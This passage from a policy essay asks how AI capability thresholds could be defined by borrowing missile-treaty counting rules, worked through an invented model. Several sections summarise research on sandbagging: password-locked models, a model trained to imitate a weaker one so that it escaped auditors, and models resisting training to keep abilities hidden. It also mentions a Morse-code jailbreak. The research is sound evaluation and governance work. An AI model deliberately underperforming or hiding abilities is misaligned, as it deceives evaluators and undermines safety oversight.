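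The attempts also have to be independent, but those within a single run aren't, because the model can see its earlier ones. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a second model judged that the last three or more answers were essentially the same. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of the runs without feedback ended this way. The models were allowed up to 999 answers, but they usually began repeating themselves after a few. A real target can also change between attempts, since its owners might notice ten failed break-ins and fix the weakness before the eleventh.

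### Models that hold back

All of these methods assume that the model isn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To study sandbagging, researchers train a *password-locked* model to do badly unless a particular word or format appears in its instructions. They can measure the model's true ability by using the password, and then check whether a testing method recovers that ability without it.

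*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and gave some of the five odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the second team. The second team had 160 hours of staff time to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. The only model it confidently recommended for use, Cedar, was a sandbagger. The first team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

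The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It now caught Cedar but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the two and a half expected from guessing. Part of the problem was that the team ran out of time before training the other sandbagger, Oak, on the hacking test where it held back.

Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying the sandbaggers. Training each sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That hardly matters for a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do, regardless of why the ability was missing from earlier results.

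The example had to come from the right test, though. When a model held back only on selected tasks, training it on other tasks failed to restore its full performance, and training against refusals had no effect. The correct examples in the contest came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A company testing the world's most capable model has no stronger model to provide examples, and it may not have human solutions to the most dangerous tasks either.

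Other studies have had less success with training. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a light form of further training brought two locked versions of a Mistral model to 39% and 21% accuracy on average, with wide variation between trials. Retraining all the weights did worse, while putting five worked examples in the prompt brought the models to 58% and 51%.

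The order reversed for models that the researchers had locked by *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the internal patterns a model relies on for an ability. There, the five examples produced scores of only 27% and 28%, while light training produced 55% and 34%. A tester who used only one of these two methods would have scored two of the four models more than 10 points below the best result from any method. The researchers' new method, which alters selected parts of the model's internal network, came within about 6 points of the best result on all four.

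*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a different approach, which alters a model's internal activity to resemble its activity when it answers honestly. On password-locked models, the method works about as well as further training, but it is less effective against circuit breaking. It also needs about 40 pairs of honest and dishonest answers. Researchers who locked the model themselves can produce these with the password, but an outside tester would first have to find a way to make the model answer honestly.

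A model might even resist the training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid trying the actions that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would have strengthened. The models kept their biosecurity and AI research abilities hidden while performing normally on related tasks.

None of this shows that commercial models sandbag. The researchers built their models to hold back, and a model that began doing so on its own might behave differently. Taylor and colleagues think such a model could be easier to catch if its written reasoning revealed the plan, or harder if it adapted to the tests. They also warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model developed on its own. Their contest involved two sandbagging models made from the same base model, which is too few to estimate how often such methods would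 fail elsewhere.

### Looking for an upper bound

In the password studies, researchers can compare the ability they have recovered with the model's true score. For a commercial model, testers know only the best score anyone has achieved. A curve that has stopped rising is useful evidence that they are near the limit, but it can mislead. On HealthBench, longer runs did not raise the score, but using the same number of tokens in a different way did. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold throughout.

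Testers who conclude that a model is below a threshold tend to rely on more than its scores. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, even though it trusted none of its three time horizon estimates for the model. It based this judgment on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR argued that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a small step beyond one it had already judged safe in these respects, with no important changes in design or training incentives. These arguments are sensible and probably right in both cases, but they would fail if a model departed sharply from the trend, and they depend on information from the company whose model is being tested.

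Testers can set an upper limit on a model's success rate under one fixed set of conditions. If a model fails a task 59 times in a row, they can be 95% confident that its chance of success on each independent attempt is below 5%, because a model with a 5% chance would fail that often less than one time in 20. Five failures show much less, since a model with a 5% chance would fail five times in a row 77% of the time. AISI's set of short hacking tasks has 71 problems, so 59 attempts at each would take 4,189 runs. These would cost about $42,000 at AISI's average for a 50-million-token run, or $250,000 if every run cost the $60 maximum, and either sum is small for a company that trains such models.

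The result would hold only for that scaffold, that token budget and a model that was not deliberately underperforming. It would also become less useful over time, because as token prices fall, users can afford longer runs than the testers paid for. AISI is trying to predict performance at large budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks. Even if both efforts succeed, testers will have to repeat the measurement whenever the conditions change.

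## Each missile rule applied to an AI threshold

No AI law or company framework copies a missile treaty's way of counting. To compare the treaty rules, this section rewrites each one as a clause about AI and applies it to the same model. The clauses, the model and its scores are invented, and the verdicts are inferences from the missile cases. Baker and Finke both look to arms control for lessons about AI, but neither applies a missile-range rule to a model's test score.

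Suppose a law sets a threshold of 50% on a sealed test. The test has 100 tasks that require a dangerous skill, and a public testing institute keeps them secret so nobody can train a model on them. A developer must lock down any model that reaches the threshold by taking it off general sale and guarding its weights.

In January, Model C scores 22% when its developer runs the test with one attempt per task. The institute's staff repeat the test with the best methods then available and get 41%. The developer starts selling the model. A year later, university researchers score 63% using the same model weights and a scaffold that did not exist the previous January.

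### The highest score in any test

> A model's score is the highest that any copy of it has obtained on the sealed test.

This clause follows the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles. Model C is legal for a year because it counts as a 41% model. It crosses the threshold on the day the researchers finish their run, and the record of that run is the evidence. The result is unlikely to be luck, since a model with an even chance at each task would solve 63 or more out of 100 only about 0.6% of the time.

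A government chose to fly a missile too far, whereas Model C's developer has done nothing since January. Anyone who can use the model and get time on the test could push it over the threshold, including a competitor that wants it off the market. Finke expects similar behaviour around the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. Companies with money at stake would work to meet the conditions regardless of what the conditions were for, and other organisations might spend money to keep the limits in place.

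Drafters could keep competitors from influencing the result by counting only the developer's own tests. Model C would then stay at 22% for as long as its developer chose not to try for a higher score, and the developer would gain a great deal by testing less.

An army can't rely on a missile that has never flown the full distance, but once the new scaffold is available, Model C's users can get the better performance even if no tester has recorded it. A rule that penalizes high scores would therefore mainly discourage people from running the tests that might produce them.

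A model can also trigger the clause by luck. If it has a 45% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it has about an 18% chance of solving 50 or more in a single test, and about an 87% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. Drafters could address this by requiring testers to reproduce any score above the threshold.

### The standard configuration, run until the gains stop

> A model's score is the one it reaches in its standard configuration when more computing time no longer raises it.

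This is the INF Treaty's rule for cruise missiles, with computing time in place of fuel. Suppose Model C's standard configuration is the product its developer sells, with an ordinary scaffold and one run per task. As testers allow more tokens, the score rises from 22% and levels off at 35%. Model C is legal in January and remains so a year later, because the researchers' scaffold isn't part of the product. Only the developer can change that, by building a better scaffold into the product.

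A clause that counts only the standard configuration gives the developer certainty, but it ignores what customers can achieve by attaching their own tools to the model. The developer also decides what is standard, so it could sell a modest default product and leave customers to improve it. It would therefore gain more from choosing a weak configuration than from skimping on tests.

Drafters would also have to define when the gains have stopped. McFadyen and colleagues offer a possible definition, though they use it only to describe their results. They take the score at the largest token budget they tested, subtract the score at half that budget, and divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. This gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 percentage point as weak growth, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

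If testers run each of the 100 tasks five times, a model's legal score could depend on one of the 500 runs. One extra success in the last doubling adds 0.2 points, which counts as a plateau, but two add 0.4 points, which does not.

On some tests, testers might never be able to afford enough tokens to reach a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on a set of hacking tasks were still improving faster than this at 50 million tokens. So were all six models tested on the TerminalBench command-line tasks at 10 million. A curve can also flatten because testers limited the running time or the number of turns, rather than because the model reached its own limit.

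### The best result from any mix

> A model's score is the highest it can reach with $1,000 per task, however a user divides the money among computing time, repeated attempts and human help, and whether or not anyone has tried that combination.

The MTCR fixes a payload of 500 kg for Category I and then counts the longest flight the design allows. The AI clause likewise fixes a budget and counts the best result achievable within it. Without a budget, the figure would be meaningless, because a team of specialists could solve all 100 tasks themselves and credit the model with a perfect score. Drafters would also need to say who may help, which in this example is someone with no specialist training.

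The invented scores below show what Model C achieves with three mixes.

| How the user spends $1,000 per task | January, best methods of the day | A year later, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 33% | 52% |
| Ten shorter runs | 38% | 58% |
| Five runs and two hours of human help | 41% | 63% |

Only the best mix of run length and number of runs matters, so testers have to search for it, and it can change with the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath. A tester who learned from the first benchmark that many short runs work best would choose badly on the second at most budgets.

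It is hard to say when Model C crossed this line. If "capable of" means what it does in the MTCR Annex, the clause made Model C illegal as soon as its training ended, because its weights could always have scored 63% with the right scaffold. But nobody knew that for a year, whereas an export official could have calculated a rocket's range before its first flight.

The MTCR Annex also suggests a different reading, in which the new scaffold is a separate product. When a government approves the export of an item, the approval also covers later software that corrects defects without improving the item's performance. Software that improves performance needs its own approval. By that logic, the researchers who wrote the scaffold crossed the threshold, not the developer. However, the Annex exempts software in the public domain, so an AI rule with the same exemption would exempt any scaffold that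 the researchers published without restrictions.

Testing less gives the developer no legal advantage, because the clause doesn't depend on tests. But it does give the developer more time in practice, because nobody can enforce the clause against Model C until somebody finds the mix that works.

### A list of names

> Model C, and every model made by altering its weights, falls under this rule whatever its score.

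The INF negotiators listed the Soviet SS-23 by name, which spared them from agreeing on its range. Legislators could list Model C in January because 41% seemed too close to the threshold, or wait for the 63% result. Either way, the model counts as over the threshold from the date they list it. After that, an inspector only needs to show that a given file contains Model C's weights. An exact copy is easy to recognise, but if someone retrains the model slightly, the new file no longer matches, and the inspector would have to show where it came from.

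A low published score might help keep a model off the list, so the developer has some reason to test less before the listing decision, but no such reason afterwards. The bigger drawback is that the list would need frequent updates. The INF Treaty named eight types of missile, which had each taken years to develop, whereas AI companies may release several models in a year.

### A ruling by experts

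> A model falls under this rule if an independent panel finds it capable of scoring 50%. The developer must supply the data and access the panel uses.

UN experts judged Iraq's Al Samoud 2 in much this way. In January, a panel on Model C would see scores of 22% and 41% and have to decide whether the model could gain the nine points needed to reach 50%. It could ask how many methods the institute had tried, whether the score was still rising when the money ran out, and how much similar models had gained in the year after their release. The panel might find the model capable of 50% before any test had produced that score. More likely, it would clear the model and set a date to review it again. Under this rule, the model crosses the threshold when the panel rules against it, and the panel's report is the evidence.

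Finke names the lack of an "adversarially robust specification of levels of capability" as an obstacle to capability limits in treaties. He means a definition that still works when people try to get around it. A panel can respond to tricks that a written clause doesn't cover, such as a deliberately weak standard configuration, but a developer can't be sure in advance how the panel will rule.

If a developer has tested very little, the panel has less evidence and might decline to rule, as the UN experts did with Iraq's Al Fatah. Drafters could prevent this by counting missing data against the developer. Similarly, the INF Treaty counted certain launch canisters as complete missiles unless their owner proved, to the other side's satisfaction, that no such missile was inside.

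### The clauses compared

| Rule copied | When Model C crosses the line | Who causes it | Evidence | Does the developer gain by testing less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in any test (INF, ballistic missiles) | A year after its release, at 63% | The researchers | Record of the run, preferably repeated | Yes, especially if only its own tests count |
| Standard configuration (INF, cruise missiles) | Never, unless the product changes | The developer, by improving its product | Product specification, and scores at rising budgets | A little, but it gains more by choosing a weak configuration |
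| Best result from any mix (MTCR) | When its training ended, though nobody knew for a year | The developer, unknowingly | A mix that scores at least 50% | Not in law, but it delays proof |
| List of names (SS-23) | On the date of listing | The legislators | Proof that the weights are Model C's | Only before the listing |
| Expert ruling (Iraq) | On the date of the ruling | The panel | The developer's data and the panel's own tests | Yes, unless missing data counts against it |

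### A lawful model becomes unlawful

Under the first clause, Model C goes from lawful to unlawful once other people get better at testing it. The developer may learn of the change from the news, when thousands of customers are already using the model.

When MTCR members agreed in 2002 to calculate a cruise missile's range at its most efficient speed and height, some missiles may have moved above 300 km without being modified. A better scaffold could similarly move an AI model above a threshold without any change to the model. The MTCR governments made their decision together at a meeting and knew when it happened, but no government decides when a university will write a better scaffold.

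A developer could reasonably object that nobody can comply with a rule whose effect depends on future inventions. But the danger is real whoever discovered it. Regulators withdraw medicines when new side effects come to light, even if the manufacturer did everything the law required. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a similar case in AI, where people discovered only after a system's release that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code.

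Much of the unfairness goes away if the law separates duties from penalties. The developer would have to lock down Model C once the institute had confirmed the 63% score, but would face no penalty for the year before. It could still be liable if it had deliberately held back in its own tests. The gap between its 22% and the institute's 41% would be a reason to investigate, but wouldn't prove that it had held back, since haste or a small budget could also explain the gap.

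Whether the model has changed is also open to dispute. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a coding agent's abilities may grow while its weights stay the same, because a person or the agent itself can rewrite the scaffold. In their example, an agent writes and reuses a script for testing parts of a program in isolation, which lets it make corrections it previously could not check. If they are right, freezing the weights guarantees that improvement will eventually stop, but the system's behavior may still change before then. They point out that AI companies schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments goes unexamined.

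This is still a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would keep a model fixed and add abilities to its scaffold one at a time, but they haven't run it. For Model C, it would also help to keep the new scaffold fixed and swap in a much weaker model. If the weaker model scores about 60%, most of the performance comes from the scaffold, and locking down Model C would achieve little. If it scores 15%, the performance depends mainly on Model C's weights.

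### Remedies

**Fixed test conditions.** The law could specify the scaffold, the number of tokens and the number of attempts. Model C's score would then stay at about 41%, or whatever those conditions gave in January, for as long as its weights stayed the same. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that companies share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it. The paper argues that any company with a weaker or vaguer threshold pressures the others to follow.

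The conditions could reflect the resources a likely attacker would have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon's framework for referring to "reliable elicitation" by malicious actors without defining the term, and recommends specifying who those actors are and what resources they have.

The objection is that attackers won't keep to the test conditions. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers had a fixed amount of time to make an AI system produce harmful content. They spent 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. The trial measured safeguards rather than skill, but a fixed test of skill could fail in the same way. Starace concludes that a score from a single scaffold describes the model with that scaffold, not the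 model alone.

Drafters could update the conditions every January. Model C would still become unlawful without changing, but on a date that everyone knew in advance.

A **duty to test** could require a developer to retest every model it still sells, say every six months, using the best methods available. This would remove most of the gain from testing less. The developer would have had to report something near 41% in January instead of 22%, and might have found the higher score before the university did.

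But a duty to test can't guarantee an answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability, and that methods for bringing out dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. Other developers can't use a method that one laboratory keeps secret, but publishing it would make it available to criminals too.

Effort is also hard to measure. If the law required a minimum budget, a developer could spend it on a poor scaffold. In Starace's comparison, the cheapest combination of model and scaffold was also the most accurate on the harder questions, so high spending doesn't prove that the tester tried hard.

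Under a **safety margin** rule, the lockdown could begin well below 50%, to allow for later improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) suggested such a buffer after reviewing techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or letting it choose among several answers. Most of the techniques improved the model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Any further training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people besides the developer could use them.

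Model C gains 22 points in a year, from 41% to 63%. A margin of 22 points would start the lockdown at 28% and catch the model in January, but only if the institute's score counts. The developer's score of 22% would still fall below the lockdown level. To catch the model from that score, the margin would have to be 41 points, and the lockdown would start at 9%, a score many harmless models would probably reach.

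Those margins are also easy to calculate only because the later score is known. In January, nobody could have said whether to allow 5 points or 40, and Anthropic gave up its own fixed buffer partly because it couldn't calculate the right size. The 50% figure may be just as uncertain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds that the science isn't refined enough to determine precisely when an ability creates a realistic threat of people losing control of an AI system. It also finds that there is no agreed way to account for abilities that become more dangerous when combined.

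A transition period could give the developer 90 days to lock down Model C after the institute confirms the 63% score. During that time, customers could move to another model and the developer could contest the result. The INF Treaty gave each side 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles.

The objection is that people may already know how to get 63% from a model that is still on sale. Destroying missiles safely takes time, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access within hours, so 90 days may be too long. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, however long it has.

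The length of the period could depend on how the developer has released the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for published weights. If harm rises in proportion to the score, a model that scores 41% and has published weights would be more dangerous than one that scores 63% under restricted access whenever its release factor was more than 1.54 times as large (63 ÷ 41). Anterola and colleagues stress that their values are illustrative, so a regulator couldn't yet use them to set deadlines.

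### Where a model differs from a missile

Models have no known equivalent of a missile running out of fuel, though there is some evidence of limits within a fixed set-up. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 coding agents, all built on two Claude models, on 55 real software faults. In every round of attempts, there was at least one fault that none of the agents fixed. The researchers' theory also assumes that each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. That ceiling would be the closest equivalent to a missile's fuel limit, but they have no way to measure it directly.

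They also cite an experiment in which a model designed its own process for improving its work. This process did better than more structured methods when the model was strong, and worse when the model was of medium ability. The result fits the idea that weights limit what a scaffold can add, but it provides no figure that a regulator could compare with 50%.

Engineers can use physics to calculate a missile's range, but no formula could have predicted Model C's 63% in January. Testers could have extended a trend from earlier models, but a trend reflects typical improvement, and the new scaffold might have been unusually good. Davidson and colleagues left open how much such techniques could improve a model when combined.

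Rivals could watch each other's missile tests. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems for checking American and Soviet arms limits. For AI, he focuses on checking large training runs through the specialised chips they need. Testing a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a system built to detect large training runs would probably miss it.

A model is also easier to alter than a missile. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train it further or remove its safety features, and every alteration raises the question of whether the result is still Model C. The INF Treaty left the same question open for missiles by not defining "type". *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that copies may matter somewhat less if high scores come to depend on large amounts of computing each time someone uses a model, and that this shift could also undermine limits based on training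 computation. Such a limit would not register Model C's rise from 41% to 63%, which involved no further training.

Unlike a missile, a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. If Model C did this in January, the new scaffold may have added no ability and only stopped the model from holding back. The scores would look the same if the scaffold had added ability, but a safety margin sized for ordinary progress could be far too small for a model that hides its abilities.

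In one respect, though, a model is easier to judge than a missile. A test flight uses up the missile, and the next one off the production line may differ, as Iraq's solid-fuel motors apparently did. Model C's weights are a fixed file, so testers can run the model thousands of times, and a result from one copy holds for every exact copy under the same conditions.

A law could therefore require the developer to deposit the weights with the institute before release. When the university reports 63%, the institute could first repeat its test from the previous January with the old methods. A score near 41% would confirm that it had the same model and that the test hadn't become easier. It could then switch to the new scaffold and also use new tasks, in case the people who built the scaffold had seen some of the old tasks and built in hints.
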